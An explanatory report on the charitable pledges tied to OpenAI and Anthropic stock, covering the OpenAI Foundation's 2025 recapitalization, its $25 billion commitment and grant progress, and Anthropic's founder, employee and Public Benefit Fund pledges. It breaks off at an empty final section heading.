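# Charitable and Equity Pledges by OpenAI, Anthropic and Their Founders

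## What has been pledged, and what must happen before the money is spent?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude, have both made very large charitable pledges that depend on the value of their own stock. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that runs the business. Since a restructuring in October 2025 (the recapitalization), the Foundation has also owned ordinary shares in OpenAI Group. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the restructuring and committed the Foundation to spending an initial $25 billion.

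Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Three separate promises depend on those shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported four days after the listing that the seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, that employees have pledged shares and the company matches them with additional shares, and that the company has put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The table values all three at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November 2026.

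| Who promised | In what asset | Approximate value | For what purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | A fixed sum in dollars, from a charity whose wealth is almost all OpenAI Group stock | $25 billion | Health and curing diseases; AI resilience, meaning work that helps society withstand AI's risks | None |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their personal Anthropic shares, or about 1.35 billion shares | $118 billion | "Philanthropic causes"; recipients undecided | None |
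| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | Anthropic shares; the company adds one or three for each share pledged | $70 billion, on *TechCrunch*'s estimate of the shares pledged | Charities that the employees choose | None for gifts held in donor-advised funds |
| Anthropic, through its Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million Anthropic shares | $74 billion | Undecided; perhaps large gifts to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people | None |

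The value of the founders' pledge depends heavily on the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counted about 1.69 billion shares among the seven founders and valued them at roughly $59 each, the price in the last private funding round. On that basis, the 80% was worth $79.4 billion on 26 October. Less than a month later, although no founder had pledged more, the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), put the pledge at $112 billion, using the $83 at which Anthropic sold shares in the listing.

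Accounts of the pledge also differ in wording. In June, Fortune (2026) described it as 80% of the founders' wealth. The wording in the registration document Anthropic filed for its listing, as quoted by Sataua, is 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic", which is a narrower promise if a founder owns much else.

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, committed a fixed dollar amount. If OpenAI's valuation falls, the commitment is still $25 billion, but the Foundation must give up more shares to pay for it. The Foundation calls the commitment "initial" on its website and gives no date for it.

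Anthropic makes its match in shares rather than cash, so other shareholders bear the cost as their stakes shrink. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg found a non-cash expense for the giving in figures Anthropic had shown prospective investors.

Canelakes calculates that the Public Benefit Fund and the matched employee pledges were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November, or nearly a quarter of what Americans gave to all charities in 2025. Anthropic's ordinary corporate commitments are much smaller: $200 million for work on AI's labor-market effects, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area.

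### Why a restructuring and a listing brought out the promises

In OpenAI's case, the reason is charity law. A US charity must keep its assets in charitable use and cannot give investors anything it owns without receiving fair value in return. OpenAI's nonprofit had two valuable assets, control of the business and a claim on profits beyond the caps on what investors could earn. Investors wanted ordinary shares without caps. The recapitalization gave them those shares and gave the nonprofit shares that Taylor valued at about $130 billion. Taylor writes that OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the state officials who supervise charities, and made several changes as a result.

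The nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By 31 December it held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing, reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Both figures are stock valuations, and the Foundation must sell shares or borrow against them before it can use that value to make cash grants.

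A stock market listing does something similar for individuals by giving them buyers and a price every trading day. Before a listing, founders and early employees may be rich on paper for years, with few chances to sell and no price except the one investors agreed to in the last funding round. Tax law gives them another reason to donate once the shares are listed. A donor who gives long-held shares to charity generally pays no tax on their rise in value and can deduct their full market price, within yearly limits. For a gift to a private foundation, the full deduction generally requires publicly traded stock.

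The founders' intentions predate the listing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the 80% pledge in an essay in January 2026, citing the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes do the most good. When the shares began trading in November 2026, the pledge acquired a market value and charities began to plan around it. ABC News cites a widely read estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The estimate is based on valuations and pledges, not grants.

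### The legal vehicles, and how much control each leaves the donor

How much say a donor keeps depends on the kind of organization that receives the shares. Five legal forms recur in the two companies' pledges, and one of them is not a charitable vehicle.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, describes a three-way balance between stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status lets directors put that purpose ahead of some profit, but it does not require the company to donate any money, and it gives the intended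 beneficiaries no power. Anthropic's account of its own governance notes that ordinarily only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue a corporation's directors. OpenAI has changed that default by leaving control with the Foundation, and Anthropic has done so by letting an independent trust choose most of its board.

Charities proper fall into two classes under US tax law. A public charity qualifies by drawing support from many donors, or by being a school, a hospital or another kind of body the law accepts. A donor who gives shares to one no longer owns them. The donor can attach conditions to the gift or take a seat on the board, but the full board decides how to spend the money, and no general rule requires it to spend a minimum each year. The OpenAI Foundation "is not private", according to the *Times* report, even though nearly all its wealth is stock in one company.

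A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. The donor also gives up ownership here, but can choose the directors and chair their meetings, and so in practice can still decide who receives grants and when the foundation sells its shares. In exchange, the foundation must follow stricter rules. The law strictly limits its dealings with insiders, limits how much of any one business it may own, and requires it to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year. A private foundation with $100 billion of such assets would have to distribute about $5 billion a year, while a public charity of the same size would have no such minimum.

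Many employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a public charity called the sponsor. The sponsor legally owns the donated assets, and the donor cannot take them back. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately and can then recommend grants, which sponsors rarely refuse. Nothing requires a yearly payout, so a donor can claim the deduction in 2027 and recommend the first grant in 2040. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy.

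A charitable LLC leaves the most control with the donor. It is an ordinary limited liability company that its owner intends to use for giving. Tax law does not treat it as a charity, so the owner gets no deduction for moving shares into it, only for what it later gives to actual charities. The owner can vote the shares, sell them, invest in businesses, pay individuals directly and generally take the assets back. Anthropic chose this form for its Public Benefit Fund and says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it wanted "adjustability between different forms of giving". It has promised not to use the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, although the LLC form would allow both.

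Control over the charitable money is separate from control over the company. Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares and lose little control over the company. They jointly own the Founder LLC, which exists to hold votes, not to make gifts, and has 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to shareholders generally. Sataua explains that a founder stays in the LLC by keeping 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing, so a founder who gives away 80% remains far above the minimum.

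### Announced, approved, paid

Pledged money passes through three stages. It is announced when someone publicly states an intention to give, approved when the giver formally awards a grant to a named recipient, and paid only when cash or shares reach that recipient.

Headlines mostly concern the earliest stage, the announcement, and announcements can overlap. In March 2026, five months after the $25 billion commitment, Fortune (2026) reported a $1 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation for similar causes, and a reader who adds the two sums may be counting the same money twice. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October 2026, shows a later stage, approval. It lists 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million. Across all its programs, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over about eight months and paid several hundred million dollars,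 according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief of 4 December 2026. Approvals had therefore reached about 4% of the $25 billion, and payments less than that.

When a pledge passes through an intermediary, it is harder to tell which stage it has reached. Anthropic's $50 million for the Bay Area goes to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, and by 23 November the first $500,000, or 1%, had gone on to a food bank and three other local causes. A transfer like this can completely fulfil the donor's pledge while working charities wait for a second decision about who gets the money. The Public Benefit Fund is at an earlier stage. Anthropic has moved 846.8 million shares into it, but Anthropic owns the Fund, so no outside recipient has gained anything yet and the money counts as announced.

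Pledged shares can lose value before the donor is able to give them away. Suppose, ignoring the company's match, that Dana, a fictional early Anthropic employee, announces on 19 November 2026 that she will give 1,000 shares to charity. The stock opens that morning at $111.50, so her local paper reports a gift of $111,500. By the close on 23 November, the same shares are worth $87,640. Both prices are real, but Dana could not have sold or donated the shares at either price because of the lockup, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. The lockup lasts up to 180 days for most employees and up to 365 days for the founders.

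The rest of the story is made up. In May 2027 the lockup ends with the stock at $70. Dana has bought a house and reconsidered how much to give. Because she hasn't transferred any shares yet, she is free to give 800 instead of 1,000. She puts them into a donor-advised fund, whose sponsor sells them at once for $56,000. After the sale, changes in the share price no longer affect the gift, and Dana can't take it back because it is irrevocable. The recipients are still undecided. In June she recommends $40,000 for a food bank, and the sponsor approves it, with half to be paid immediately and half in a year if the food bank has opened a second site. She has no plan for the other $16,000.

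The food bank has $20,000 of a gift that the paper reported as $111,500. The gift shrank by $41,500 because the share price fell, and by another $14,000 because Dana had second thoughts. Another $16,000 is in the account with no recipient, and $20,000 is being held pending the second site. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, was referring to the later steps when he told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If the stock had been at $140 in May, Dana's 800 shares would have brought in $112,000, slightly more than the paper reported, but with the same grant the food bank would still have received $20,000 that June.

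## What did the OpenAI Foundation promise in 2025, and what does it own?

The OpenAI Foundation can promise $25 billion only because of the shares it received in October 2025, which replaced a claim on OpenAI's profits dating from 2019. Until 2019, OpenAI had relied on donations, including $137 million in cash, but its leaders had come to think they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that works on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work. According to OpenAI (2024), they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, capped what investors and employees could earn from it, and left everything above the caps to the nonprofit.

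Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the investors' cap at 100 times their original holding. The nonprofit would be paid last, so it would collect large sums only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. It may also have had a small ordinary stake. A former OpenAI employee and several advocates who opposed the change put that stake at about 2% in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), based on press reports from 2023.

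Almost none of this appeared in the nonprofit's accounts. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists contributions of $4,433 and year-end net assets of $14,048,303, down from $21.1 million a year earlier. The return mentions an interest in the operating companies, but total assets of $14.7 million are too small to include that interest at anything near its market value. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October. The jump from $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end is a poor measure of what the nonprofit gained, because much of it comes from putting a price for the first time on something the nonprofit already had in another form.

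### From separation to the October 2025 closing

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI's board published a plan to separate the nonprofit from the for-profit. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

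Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. In January 2025, press reports put the stake under discussion at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain puts that at roughly 9% of the company at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, or 19% at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion.

Opposition had started before the plan was official. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 based on news reports. Nonprofit leaders, civil-rights groups and labor advocates formed a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, which now has more than 60 member organizations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They were concerned about corporate governance and about whether assets built up for the public would stay in public use.

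On 5 May 2025, the board reversed itself and OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, crediting conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California (OpenAI, 2025). In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would still replace its capped-profit structure with one "where everyone has stock". He argued that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many such efforts. He added that the change was "not a sale".

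Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* on 11 September that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. It was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed on 28 October. By then, the two attorneys general had agreed not to object, in return for terms that mostly concern control and safety.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | After 28 October 2025 |
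|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Direct control by the nonprofit | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove the company's directors; can block model releases on safety grounds |
| Ordinary equity | About 2%, on 2023 press reports | About 9% to 19%, on press reports of $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion |
| Profits above the caps | All of them | None | None, because the caps are gone |
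| Rights to further shares | None reported | None reported | A warrant of undisclosed size |

### A 26% stake and a warrant

The Foundation owns the same kind of stock as other shareholders, so its shares gain or lose value in proportion with theirs. Its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists ownership at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion. That figure and the Foundation's $130 billion both imply a company worth about $500 billion. The $130 billion is sometimes mistaken for the value of the whole company, as in The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

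The Foundation's 26% figure is for a single day. Its percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares to investors or employees, unless the Foundation receives some of them. Even then, the shares it already holds may rise in value.

The rights to further shares are a warrant, a contract that lets its holder buy stock at a set price in the future. To receive any of this stock, the Foundation must wait 15 years, until about October 2040, and the share price must rise more than tenfold. The higher the share price is above the set price at that point, the more stock the Foundation receives.

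OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the formula, but one common arrangement would fit its description. If the warrant covers *N* shares at a set price *K*, and the stock is at a higher price *S* when the warrant expires, the holder pays nothing and receives *N* × (*S* − *K*)/*S* shares. With *K* at ten times the starting price, the Foundation would get nothing if the stock were at exactly that price, and half of *N* if it were at twenty times the starting price. It would always get fewer than *N* shares, however high the price.

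The warrant's test applies to the price of a share, so OpenAI could reach a valuation of $5 trillion, ten times that of October 2025, and still fail it if much of the growth came from selling new shares. OpenAI's explanation says the price that counts is the one at expiration, while Not For Private Gain describes the trigger more loosely, as a tenfold increase over the next 15 years. On OpenAI's wording, the warrant would be worthless if the stock stood at twelve times its starting price in 2033 but only eight times in 2040. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed, when the same nonprofit is supposed to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

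A right like this can be valuable long before it pays anything, because extreme outcomes are possible over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the equity at about $140.2 billion and the share rights at $26.8 billion as of 31 December 2025. Those rights are presumably the warrant, since OpenAI has described no others. So about a sixth of the Foundation's reported wealth may end up worthless.

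If the Foundation still owned 26% of OpenAI at the end of the year, its $140.2 billion of equity implies that the company was worth about $539 billion. A smaller stake would imply a higher value. The Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily (2026), which traces the $167 billion to a new tax filing, says the figure has almost certainly grown during 2026 with OpenAI's valuation. OpenAI's shares had no public market price at the end of 2025, but in June 2026 the company submitted preliminary papers for a listing, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026).

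The $25 billion commitment looks modest next to these holdings, at about 18% of the year-end equity, excluding the warrant. The Foundation also has programs on jobs and community groups outside the commitment, but it has not said how much of the other 82% it will spend in total. A spokesperson told reporters only that the shares will support its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

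### The wording of the $25 billion commitment

The commitment is based on one sentence in Taylor's announcement on the day of the closing. He wrote that the Foundation "will initially focus on a $25B commitment across two areas": "Health and curing ..." and "Technical solutions to AI resilience".

Most readers have taken "initially" to mean that $25 billion is a first installment, with more to follow. But the word grammatically modifies "focus", so it could also mean that the Foundation will begin with these two areas and may later turn to others. The sentence also doesn't contain a verb such as "spend" or "grant". In the descriptions that follow, the Foundation funds scientists and health datasets, and devotes "resources" to practical work on resilience. That wording allows for investments, loans or free computing as well as grants.

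The announcement gives no start date, end date or yearly minimum for the $25 billion. That makes the pledge hard to break, because the Foundation is never clearly behind. The agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, dated the day before, does not mention the pledge.

The pledge also leaves open how the money will be divided between the two areas. The Foundation could keep its word by giving $24 billion to medical research and $1 billion to AI resilience, or the reverse. For anyone hoping that the money will reach AI safety, this matters more than the total, because the pledge guarantees no particular amount for safety.

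Five months later, Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, referred to "our previously announced $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience". The wording no longer includes "initially" or "technical solutions". The second omission widens what can count toward the commitment. The resilience program he described includes research on how AI affects children and young people, much of which would be hard to call a technical solution. The health program is now called Life Sciences & Curing Diseases, to reflect an emphasis on biology and medical research.

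In the March update, Taylor gave the first sum with a timeframe, writing that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year. Only part of this counts toward the $25 billion commitment made in October, although The Next Web treated it as an early tranche. The $1 billion covers life sciences, AI resilience, jobs and economic impact, and community programs. The last two fall outside the October commitment, and Taylor said only that the total "includes" early investments toward it. The Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants by December 2026, so at most that amount could count toward the $25 billion, and the true figure is probably lower.

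### Was the nonprofit fairly paid?

Critics of the recapitalization accept that $130 billion is a lot of money but say the nonprofit gave up something worth more. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put this most bluntly in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. Transformer reports that he thinks a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

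These figures depend on the company's assumed value. At the October valuation of $500 billion, adding $250 billion to the $130 billion the Foundation received would give it 76% of OpenAI. At $1 trillion, the valuation Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to seek in a listing, adding the same amount would bring its stake to 51%. Both percentages fit his "more than half".

The same comparison can be made without his numbers. Let *V* be everything OpenAI will ever pay out to its owners, and *C* the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps. The old claim gave the nonprofit *V* − *C* once *V* had passed *C*, and very little before that. The new stake gives it 0.26*V* from the first dollar. The two are equal when *V* = *C*/0.74. If *V* is larger than that, the old claim would have been worth more to the nonprofit.

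The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine once estimated *C* at about $272 billion. Mowshowitz, who quotes the estimate, believes it was too low at the time, and OpenAI has raised more money since. The table below therefore also uses $500 billion as an illustration. It leaves out the 2% stake, the warrant, any future dilution and the years the nonprofit might have had to wait.

| Total paid to owners | Old claim, if the caps add up to $272 billion | Old claim, if the caps add up to $500 billion | 26% stake |
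|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With the lower cap the old claim pulls ahead at about $368 billion, and with the higher one at about $676 billion.

Nobody knows *V*, and that uncertainty strengthens the critics' case. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. The average payout is $500 billion, so a 26% stake is worth $130 billion on average, just as if the $500 billion were certain. The old claim would be worth at least $450 billion on average under either cap, because nearly all of its value comes from the unlikely case where OpenAI succeeds on a huge scale. The 26% should satisfy someone who expects OpenAI to become a large but ordinary technology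 company, but not someone who believes what its founders used to say about AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

Critics can overstate this. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation, based on the economist Anton Korinek's work, that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, with the overwhelming majority going to the nonprofit. He calls it "deeply silly" as a basis for valuation, but still thinks most of the money OpenAI might make would come from futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

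OpenAI's main reply, as Taylor wrote, is that the nonprofit's equity will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company." That is true, but it would be equally true of a 5% stake, and it does not answer the objection. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received every dollar of profit after investors reached their caps, whereas it now gets 26 cents of each dollar.

OpenAI has better arguments, including one about timing. Taylor pointed out that the nonprofit now has a path to large resources "before AGI arrives", whereas the old claim paid little until investors had collected their full return. A charity that wants to prepare society for advanced AI has good reason to prefer money early. Altman's remark about a world of many AGI companies also helps justify the price, though he did not use it that way. If several companies divide the market, profits above the caps become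 less likely, and a claim on them is worth less. OpenAI also says it needed ordinary shares to raise the capital its work requires. If so, keeping the caps might have left the nonprofit with a larger portion of a much smaller company.

Mowshowitz disputes this last point. He argues that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on existing investments. Instead, Microsoft and other early investors received an enormous gain and gave nothing in return. OpenAI did not explain in its May and October 2025 announcements why the old investments had to change too, and this seems to be the weakest part of its case.

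The warrant restores some of the lost upside only if the share price rises tenfold from its October 2025 level, which would value the company at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Between the break-even point and $5 trillion, the Foundation has only its 26% stake, and its old claim would have been worth more. OpenAI describes the Foundation as "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Since Microsoft started with slightly more stock, that description seems to depend on the warrant or on Microsoft selling shares. At the year-end valuation, the Foundation's equity and share rights together came to about 31% of the company, assuming its stake was still 26%.

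In January 2025, the nonprofit was reportedly offered about $30 billion to give up both its control and its claim on profits. By October, it had kept a good deal of control and received more than four times as much. OpenAI's valuation had risen, but the nonprofit's percentage had too, so bargaining must have helped set the price. If the press reports were right, the early figure looks low, but this does not establish that 26% was enough.

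OpenAI says that independent financial advisers counseled the Foundation's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general made the nonprofit's fair financial treatment one of her three aims and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to help analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California relied more heavily on OpenAI's own statements, agreeing not to object based on the company's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Neither document contains a valuation.

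Not For Private Gain proposed comparing the 26% stake and the warrant with the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, using the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. This test wouldn't require anyone to guess at the future of AGI. The group thought the new holdings were unlikely to be worth as much as the old rights. Outsiders can't make the comparison because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps in force before the recapitalization or the number of shares the warrant covers.

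## How much has the OpenAI Foundation paid, and how long would $25 billion take?

The recapitalization left the OpenAI Foundation with far more wealth to give away than it had ever had. In 2024 the nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants, according to The Next Web, which is consistent with the fall of about $7 million in its net assets that year. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, EconoTimes reports. Nearly all of that was a single round of community grants in December, which Newsday put at $40.5 million.

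Taylor's update of 24 March 2026 set the Foundation's target of at least $1 billion within a year, so the deadline is late March 2027. The Foundation has since announced money program by program, and some announcements are firmer than others.

In April, Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences program, wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was working to finalize more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. In May, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now heads the Foundation's resilience program, and Siddarth committed an initial $250 million in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* to a program on jobs and the economy, with the first initiatives due later in the year. That money is for "grants, partnerships, and direct work", so the Foundation may spend some of it on its own projects. In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that more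 than $130 million in resilience grants was close to final.

The later announcements describe grants to recipients the Foundation had already chosen. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reported more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The second community fund followed in October. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* covers the last $9.5 million of the first community fund and counts the new $50 million toward the $1 billion target.

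| Date | Purpose | Amount | Stage at that date | Part of the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All grants that year | $7.6 million | Granted | No |
| December 2025 | Community grants, first round | $40.5 million | Approved | No |
| 24 March 2026 | All programs, over the next year | At least $1 billion | Announced | Partly |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's research | Over $100 million | Announced, awards not yet final | Yes |
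| Spring 2026 | Community grants, rest of the 2025 fund | $9.5 million | Approved | No |
| 27 May 2026 | Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | Announced | Not at present |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Announced, awards not yet final | Yes |
| 15 September 2026 | Life sciences datasets | Over $125 million | Approved | Yes |
| 1 October 2026 | Community grants, 2026 fund | $50 million | Approved | No |
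| 4 December 2026 | All programs, previous eight months | $1 billion | Approved, on press reports; several hundred million dollars paid | Partly |

Adding up the rows would count the same money two or three times, because the $1 billion announced in March and the $1 billion reported in December both include most of the 2026 awards. In September, OpenAI, the company, committed a separate $1 billion to a cyberdefense program that offers operators of essential services AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That sum doesn't belong in the table, but it is easy to confuse with the Foundation's money because the Foundation's resilience program also covers cybersecurity.

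The figures in the last row are the least certain. They come from Chinese news briefs, including one by STAR Market Daily, that give no source for them. The briefs cite a tax filing for the value of the Foundation's shares, but that filing covers 2025, so it can't be the source of these figures. The briefs also quote a Foundation spokesperson, so the figures may have come from the Foundation, perhaps through the *New York Times* report on the same filing. The Foundation's own program announcements give individual amounts but no running total of approvals or payments.

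The $1 billion is plausible, but the table accounts for only part of it. The Alzheimer's, resilience, dataset and October community grants add up to about $405 million. If the Foundation has also approved the entire $250 million for jobs and the economy, the total is $655 million. At least another $345 million would have to come from awards that aren't in the table.

If the press figure is right, the Foundation approved enough money to reach its March target almost four months early, but it may still miss the target if only payments count. Taylor's word "invest" could refer to approvals or payments, and "several hundred million" could mean $300 million or $800 million. A gap between approvals and payments is normal in research funding, where a funder often approves several years of work at once and pays for it in yearly installments.

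According to a footnote by Zaremba, only the awards for life sciences and AI resilience count toward the $25 billion, which the Foundation will invest "in the years ahead". According to another footnote, work on AI's economic impacts is part of "the broader AI resilience agenda", but the Foundation is developing it as a separate program because of its scale. The $250 million for that work is therefore outside the commitment for now, though the Foundation could cite the footnote as a reason to count it later. The awards in the table that do count total about $355 million, or 1.4% of the $25 billion.

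### How long the commitment would take at different rates

The $25 billion commitment is about 15% of the $167 billion in shares and share rights that the Foundation held at the end of 2025. Spending $1 billion a year would use 0.6% of those holdings annually and take 25 years, until 2051. At 5% a year, roughly the rate the law requires of private foundations but not of this one, the Foundation would pay out $8.35 billion a year and finish in three years.

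These percentages slightly overstate what the Foundation can spend, because $26.8 billion of the total is share rights, which are unlikely to produce any stock before about 2040. Five percent a year of the $140.2 billion of equity alone is about $7 billion, and at that rate the $25 billion commitment would take a little over three and a half years.

The 25-year figure, however, is too optimistic because it counts the full $1 billion toward the $25 billion. About 54% of the $655 million in 2026 program money with published amounts went to life sciences and resilience. If that mix continued at $1 billion a year, the commitment would take 46 years.

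Spending is unlikely to stay flat, though. If the Foundation spent $1 billion in the first year and doubled the amount every year, it would have spent $15 billion after four years and $31 billion after five, passing $25 billion during the fifth year.

| Yearly spending | Years to reach $25 billion if all of it counts | Years if 54% counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, flat | 25 | 46 |
| $1 billion, growing 20% a year | 9.8 | 12.7 |
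| $1 billion, doubling each year | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| $8.35 billion, flat | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The time needed depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting amount. If grants double every year, counting only about half the money instead of all of it adds less than a year. But doubling soon becomes hard to manage, because in the fifth year the Foundation would need a budget of $16 billion, about 390 times what it granted in 2025. Its giving has grown faster than that recently, from $7.6 million to $41 million to a reported $1 billion, but growth from such a small base is a poor guide to what a large institution can sustain.

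Delay also makes the pledge cheaper to keep. If prices rise 3% a year, paying $1 billion a year for 25 years is worth about $17.4 billion in today's money. The Foundation may also have to sell fewer shares if it waits. At the year-end valuation, $25 billion is about 18% of its equity, but if the stock doubles before it sells, the same sum is 9%. The Foundation would keep that gain because it pledged a fixed dollar amount instead of 18% of its shares, which would have grown in value with the company.

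### How the Foundation can turn shares into cash

Most grants require cash, because a laboratory can't pay salaries with shares that have no public market. At OpenAI Group's year-end valuation of about $539 billion, the Foundation would need to sell less than 0.2% of the company to raise $1 billion, and about 4.6% to raise the full $25 billion. A charity generally owes no tax on the gain, so it keeps nearly everything a buyer pays. The Foundation would also keep its power to appoint OpenAI's directors if it sold ordinary shares.

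Before a company lists, its shareholders usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company or a group of investors offers to buy shares at a set price for a few weeks. The company normally has to agree, since private companies restrict who may own their shares. Buyers also bring a limited amount of money, so any sale by the Foundation would leave less for employees hoping to sell. The Foundation's position is awkward because it appoints the directors who would approve the terms.

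A stock market listing would make selling much easier. OpenAI confidentially submitted draft papers for one in June 2026. This lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, review OpenAI's accounts before the public sees them, and it does not commit OpenAI to a date. OpenAI would have to publish the papers at least 15 days before it started marketing shares to investors. The shares do not seem to have started trading by early December, since the press was still using the year-end 2025 valuation and guessing how much the stake had grown.

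Even after a listing, the Foundation would probably have to wait out a lockup, which often lasts about six months. It would then face a limit on sales by controlling shareholders, who can generally sell up to 1% of a company's shares on the open market in any three months, or more if trading is heavy. At a valuation of $539 billion, that would allow sales of more than $21 billion a year. The limit would therefore not be much of an obstacle to spending 5% a year, though a falling share price could hold the Foundation back.

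The Foundation could also borrow against its shares. It would get cash immediately and still benefit if the share price rose, but it would owe interest, and a sharp fall in the price could force it to add collateral or sell shares at a low price. Lenders typically advance only a fraction of the shares' value, and probably a small fraction when the shares can't be sold quickly.

Finally, OpenAI Group could donate money to the Foundation. Because the Foundation owns 26% of the company, each dollar donated would reduce the value of its stake by about 26 cents, leaving it with a net gain of about 74 cents at the other shareholders' expense. A dividend would be a much clumsier way to do this because every shareholder would receive one, so the company would have to pay out about $3.85 billion for the Foundation to get $1 billion.

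The Foundation must have used at least one of these methods, or a similar one. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and granted $41 million that year, and its reported payments in 2026 are many times larger. It hasn't said in its grant announcements where the cash came from. A gift from the company seems the most likely source of the early money, because OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025, three months before the nonprofit received its new shares. The larger sums paid in 2026 could have come from any of the methods except a listing. A charity's annual tax return lists donations, loans and proceeds from selling assets separately, so the 2026 return should show where the money came from, probably in late 2027 if the Foundation keeps to the same filing schedule.

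### Spending quickly or slowly

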